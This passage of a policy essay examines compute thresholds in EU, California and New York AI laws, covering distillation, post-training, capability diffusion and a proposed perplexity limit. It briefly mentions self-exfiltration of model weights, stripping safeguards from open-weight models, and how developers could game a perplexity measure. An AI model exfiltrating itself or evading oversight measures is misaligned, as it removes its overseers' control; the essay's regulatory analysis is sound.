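| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold |
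|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 36% |
| Mixture-of-experts example | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 97% |

Both example models' training compute is well below the EU threshold and less than 4% of the state thresholds. The dense model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶.

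The rule gives only an approximate total, and the European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters for Kimi K3, whose true figure could be as high as 1.3 × 10²⁵ on the assumption above, but not for the example models. Developers must count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so training with 8-bit arithmetic saves time and money without lowering the total.

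A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Training the dense example model would therefore take 1,000 of these chips about 19 weeks, or longer at realistic speeds. A cloud company could easily notice a job of that size and report it.

If a developer instead rented newer chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, for $2 an hour each, training the dense model would cost about $5 million and the mixture of experts about $4 million. Reaching the EU threshold would cost about $14 million, and reaching the state thresholds about $140 million. These figures leave out staff, failed experiments and data.

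### Distilled models and inherited weights

In distillation, a small student model can learn from a larger teacher using far less compute than it took to train the teacher. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter identify three uses of compute in this process: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student. Policies typically count only the student's training, though the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. In an early example, the student model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the compute.

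Under the EU's guidelines, developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher model but include the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public, even data they discard. If a teacher model generates 100 solutions and the developer keeps the best 10, the developer has to count the compute for all 100.

This rule makes little difference for a small student, such as the 3-billion-parameter one in the earlier example. The guidelines do not mention a teacher that supplies probabilities instead of text, but their general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. Even including the teacher's compute, the total is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. One hundred A100s could do that much arithmetic in about a month, and a cloud company would have little reason to notice a job of that size.

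Leaving out the teacher's training is defensible. If a teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and all of it counted, every student of that teacher would exceed the EU threshold tenfold, even a simple spam filter trained on a few thousand of its answers. The exemption for public data is harder to defend. The Commission exempts this data because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text, but the exemption lets anyone who trains on a published collection of a teacher's answers ignore the compute used to generate those answers.

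The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model distilled from a frontier model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The March 2026 amendment dropped this clause along with the dollar thresholds.

Even without the repeal, the clause would not have covered most small models. At the rental prices assumed above, $5 million pays for 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the dense example model from scratch. Training the 3-billion-parameter student would cost about $25,000, or roughly $110,000 including the cost of running the teacher. A student with only one of its teacher's skills might not have counted as having similar capabilities. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million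 training frontier models, so an outsider who distilled one of those models would have been exempt. The repeal mainly affected mid-sized models that large developers distill from their own frontier models.

Under the EU guidelines, a model's training-compute total includes the compute used to train any existing weights that go into it. Someone who prunes a frontier model to a tenth of its size therefore has to count the frontier model's training compute, while someone who trains a new model of that smaller size on the frontier model's answers does not, even though the two small models could be equally dangerous.

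California and New York also count compute from both the original training run and later changes. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the codified text, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model usually takes on a provider's obligations only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model like Kimi K2, that would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, or $1.4 million at the same rental price. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who strips them from an open-weight model does not become its provider, even if the change makes the model dangerous.

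### Post-training and tools

All three laws count post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. But they give each FLOP the same weight, and a FLOP spent on reasoning training can add much more ability than one spent on predicting text. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same base model and received reasoning training that likely used less than 10% as much compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer when answering, which does not add to training compute.

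In a clearer case, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's training. Adding a fifth to the dense example model's total would bring it to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14%. R1-Zero's fine-tuning had already exceeded that range. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total, so the recommendation is now out of date.

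The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers might generate millions of answers to build a reward model. Epoch's article also mentions that Kimi K2's developers used models to create whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and grading rules. A good environment can improve many later models, and there is no simple rule for assigning its compute to any one of them.

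Tools, search and repeated attempts also improve a model's performance after training, without using more training compute. An assessor who allows for them when estimating the minimum size of a dangerous model therefore can't compare that estimate with a legal threshold as if training compute alone determined performance.

### Older capabilities spread while leaders move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models what happens as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models than before (the performance effect).

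The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. According to Pilz and colleagues, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a similar rate for language models.

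These rates give a rough estimate of how long a capability takes to spread. If the combined effect of cheaper chips and better methods doubles every d months, a developer with 1/r of the leader's budget reaches the same capability after a delay of

delay = d × log₂(r)

Doubling times of 24 and 9 months combine to give a d of about 6.5 months. A developer with $5 million would then match a $140 million training run about 31 months later, and one with a thousandth of the leader's budget would need more than five years. If the leader kept spending the same amount, it would have a much better model by then and still be ahead by the same factor in effective compute.

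Real delays can be much shorter, because this calculation assumes that everyone trains their own models from scratch. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. The best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 10 months on most tests. Distillation also gives a late developer some of the benefit of a leader's compute. However, leaders continue to raise their budgets and may keep their best methods secret, which increases the delay for anyone training from scratch.

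Leaders might use their better models for defense, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well when further improvement in a capability no longer helps with the task. If a small model can already write a fraudulent email that fools an employee, a larger model adds little, and the small model's owner has caught up with the leaders. Defense may also be inherently harder than attack. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a protein model cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model.

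They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they point out exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Similar specialized tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and they might fall outside laws that cover only general-purpose models.

### The case for a threshold as a first filter

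Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is a crude measure of risk, but they defend thresholds as a way to decide which models regulators should examine first. A regulator can then use tests and risk assessments to decide what protections a model needs. The threshold can also trigger precautions, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Much of the case for training-compute thresholds is practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when it has no model to test, and a cloud company can check the estimate without learning the developer's secrets. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute (the FLOP count adjusted for better training methods) would track danger better, but they are harder to obtain and come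 later.

Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to evade is weaker. They argue that using less compute produces a less capable model if the design and training method stay the same. But distillation is a different training method, and it lets a developer benefit from compute that counted toward another model. This matters less if the threshold is only a first filter, because the teacher model may already have crossed it and been examined for dangerous capabilities. It matters a lot if regulators assume that any model below the threshold is safe, which Heim and Koessler advise against.

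The filter also depends on dangerous capabilities appearing in large training runs first. That is plausible for complete attacks on well-defended networks, which only leading closed models have carried out in AISI's tests. But OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of those models, and a specialist could aim for one dangerous skill that the leading developers never trained for.

### Capability tests, developer duties and lower thresholds

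Capability tests measure dangerous capabilities directly, so they work regardless of a model's size or training history. They also take little compute to run on small models. Processing 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated network attacks, would take the dense example model about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two-millionths of its training compute. Such a run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, ten runs on each of 5,000 models would cost about $60,000, not counting staff or the simulated networks.

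Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a test can warn defenders but can't undo the release. A test can miss an ability if the testers leave the safeguards in place or give the model poor tools. Someone also needs a way to choose which models to test. A regulator could use a short automated test or the number of downloads in addition to training compute.

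Another option is to regulate developers instead of individual models, which Epoch suggests would avoid arguments about which compute counts. California and New York already consider a company's revenue, but the duties they impose still concern its frontier models. A large developer that distilled a dangerous 3-billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOP would not have to cover that model in its published safety plan. California only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

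Extending the duties to everything a large developer releases would close that gap and add little burden for small companies. But it wouldn't cover a small group that distills an open-weight model or trains on published answers. A rule for companies with $500 million in revenue might cover Sina Weibo, which built VibeThinker-3B from a small open-weight model, but it wouldn't cover a few people using the same method.

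Lower thresholds would cover more small models but also far more harmless ones. To include the 3-billion-parameter student, the threshold would have to be below 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $110,000 at the assumed rental price. Many universities and businesses train models on that scale, and Puri's estimates show a similar overlap between harmful and ordinary uses of compute. A low threshold may still make sense for light duties such as registration. The EU already uses one, based on models with about a billion parameters, as part of its test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

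### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick:

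perplexity = 2^(average loss per token, in bits)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. It has one clear advantage over training compute, which is that it measures the finished model. A student model that predicts text as well as its teacher has the same perplexity, however little compute its own training took.

In December, Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan replied in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

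A developer can easily game the measure. Suppose a model correctly gives one word a 90% chance of coming next and another word 10%. Its perplexity is 1.38. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 75% and 25%, perplexity rises to 1.49, so the model looks worse. But the first word is still more likely, so a program that always picks the most likely word would write the same text. An auditor with access to the weights could undo this trick, though other methods might be harder to detect.

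Perplexity is also a poor way to find small dangerous models. Predicting text well requires many rare facts that a small specialist model doesn't need. VibeThinker-3B would probably predict general text much worse than DeepSeek V3.2, although the two score about the same in competition mathematics. A perplexity limit set near the best human performance would miss a small model that was dangerous in only one field. OpenAI's proposal concerns superhuman general ability, so this isn't a failure of the proposal, but it leaves the problem of small models unsolved.

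### What a threshold can still do if dangerous models are small

A threshold can still give governments early warning. If a new capability appears first in an expensive training run, the law can require the developer to test for it and report it before cheaper models have it too. But the warning may be short. Large developers in California send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal model use about every three months. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 10 months, officials might receive only one to three of these summaries before one reaches a similar level.

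Security rules for large models also remain useful. A stolen frontier model would immediately give a thief capabilities that small models might take months or years to reach, and its size makes the theft easier to prevent. The EU guidelines treat the theft or self-exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a serious incident that its developer must report. In California and New York, a theft counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury, so officials may not hear about it in time to prepare.

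A threshold can't keep an existing capability out of reach permanently, and falling below the threshold is no evidence that a model is safe. To keep covering models with a fixed capability, a threshold would have to fall as training methods improve. If the compute required for that capability halves every nine months, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁵ after two and a half years and 10²⁴ after five. The same threshold couldn't also keep covering only the most advanced models, because it would have to rise to keep up with the largest training runs, whose compute has grown about fourfold a year.

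California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, so that "frontier model" continues to mean a model at the frontier of development. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require further legislation.

Such legislation would need a trigger other than training compute, such as a capability test. It could also regulate the other things an attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening synthetic DNA orders, which would work the same way regardless of the size of the model that helped plan the attack.
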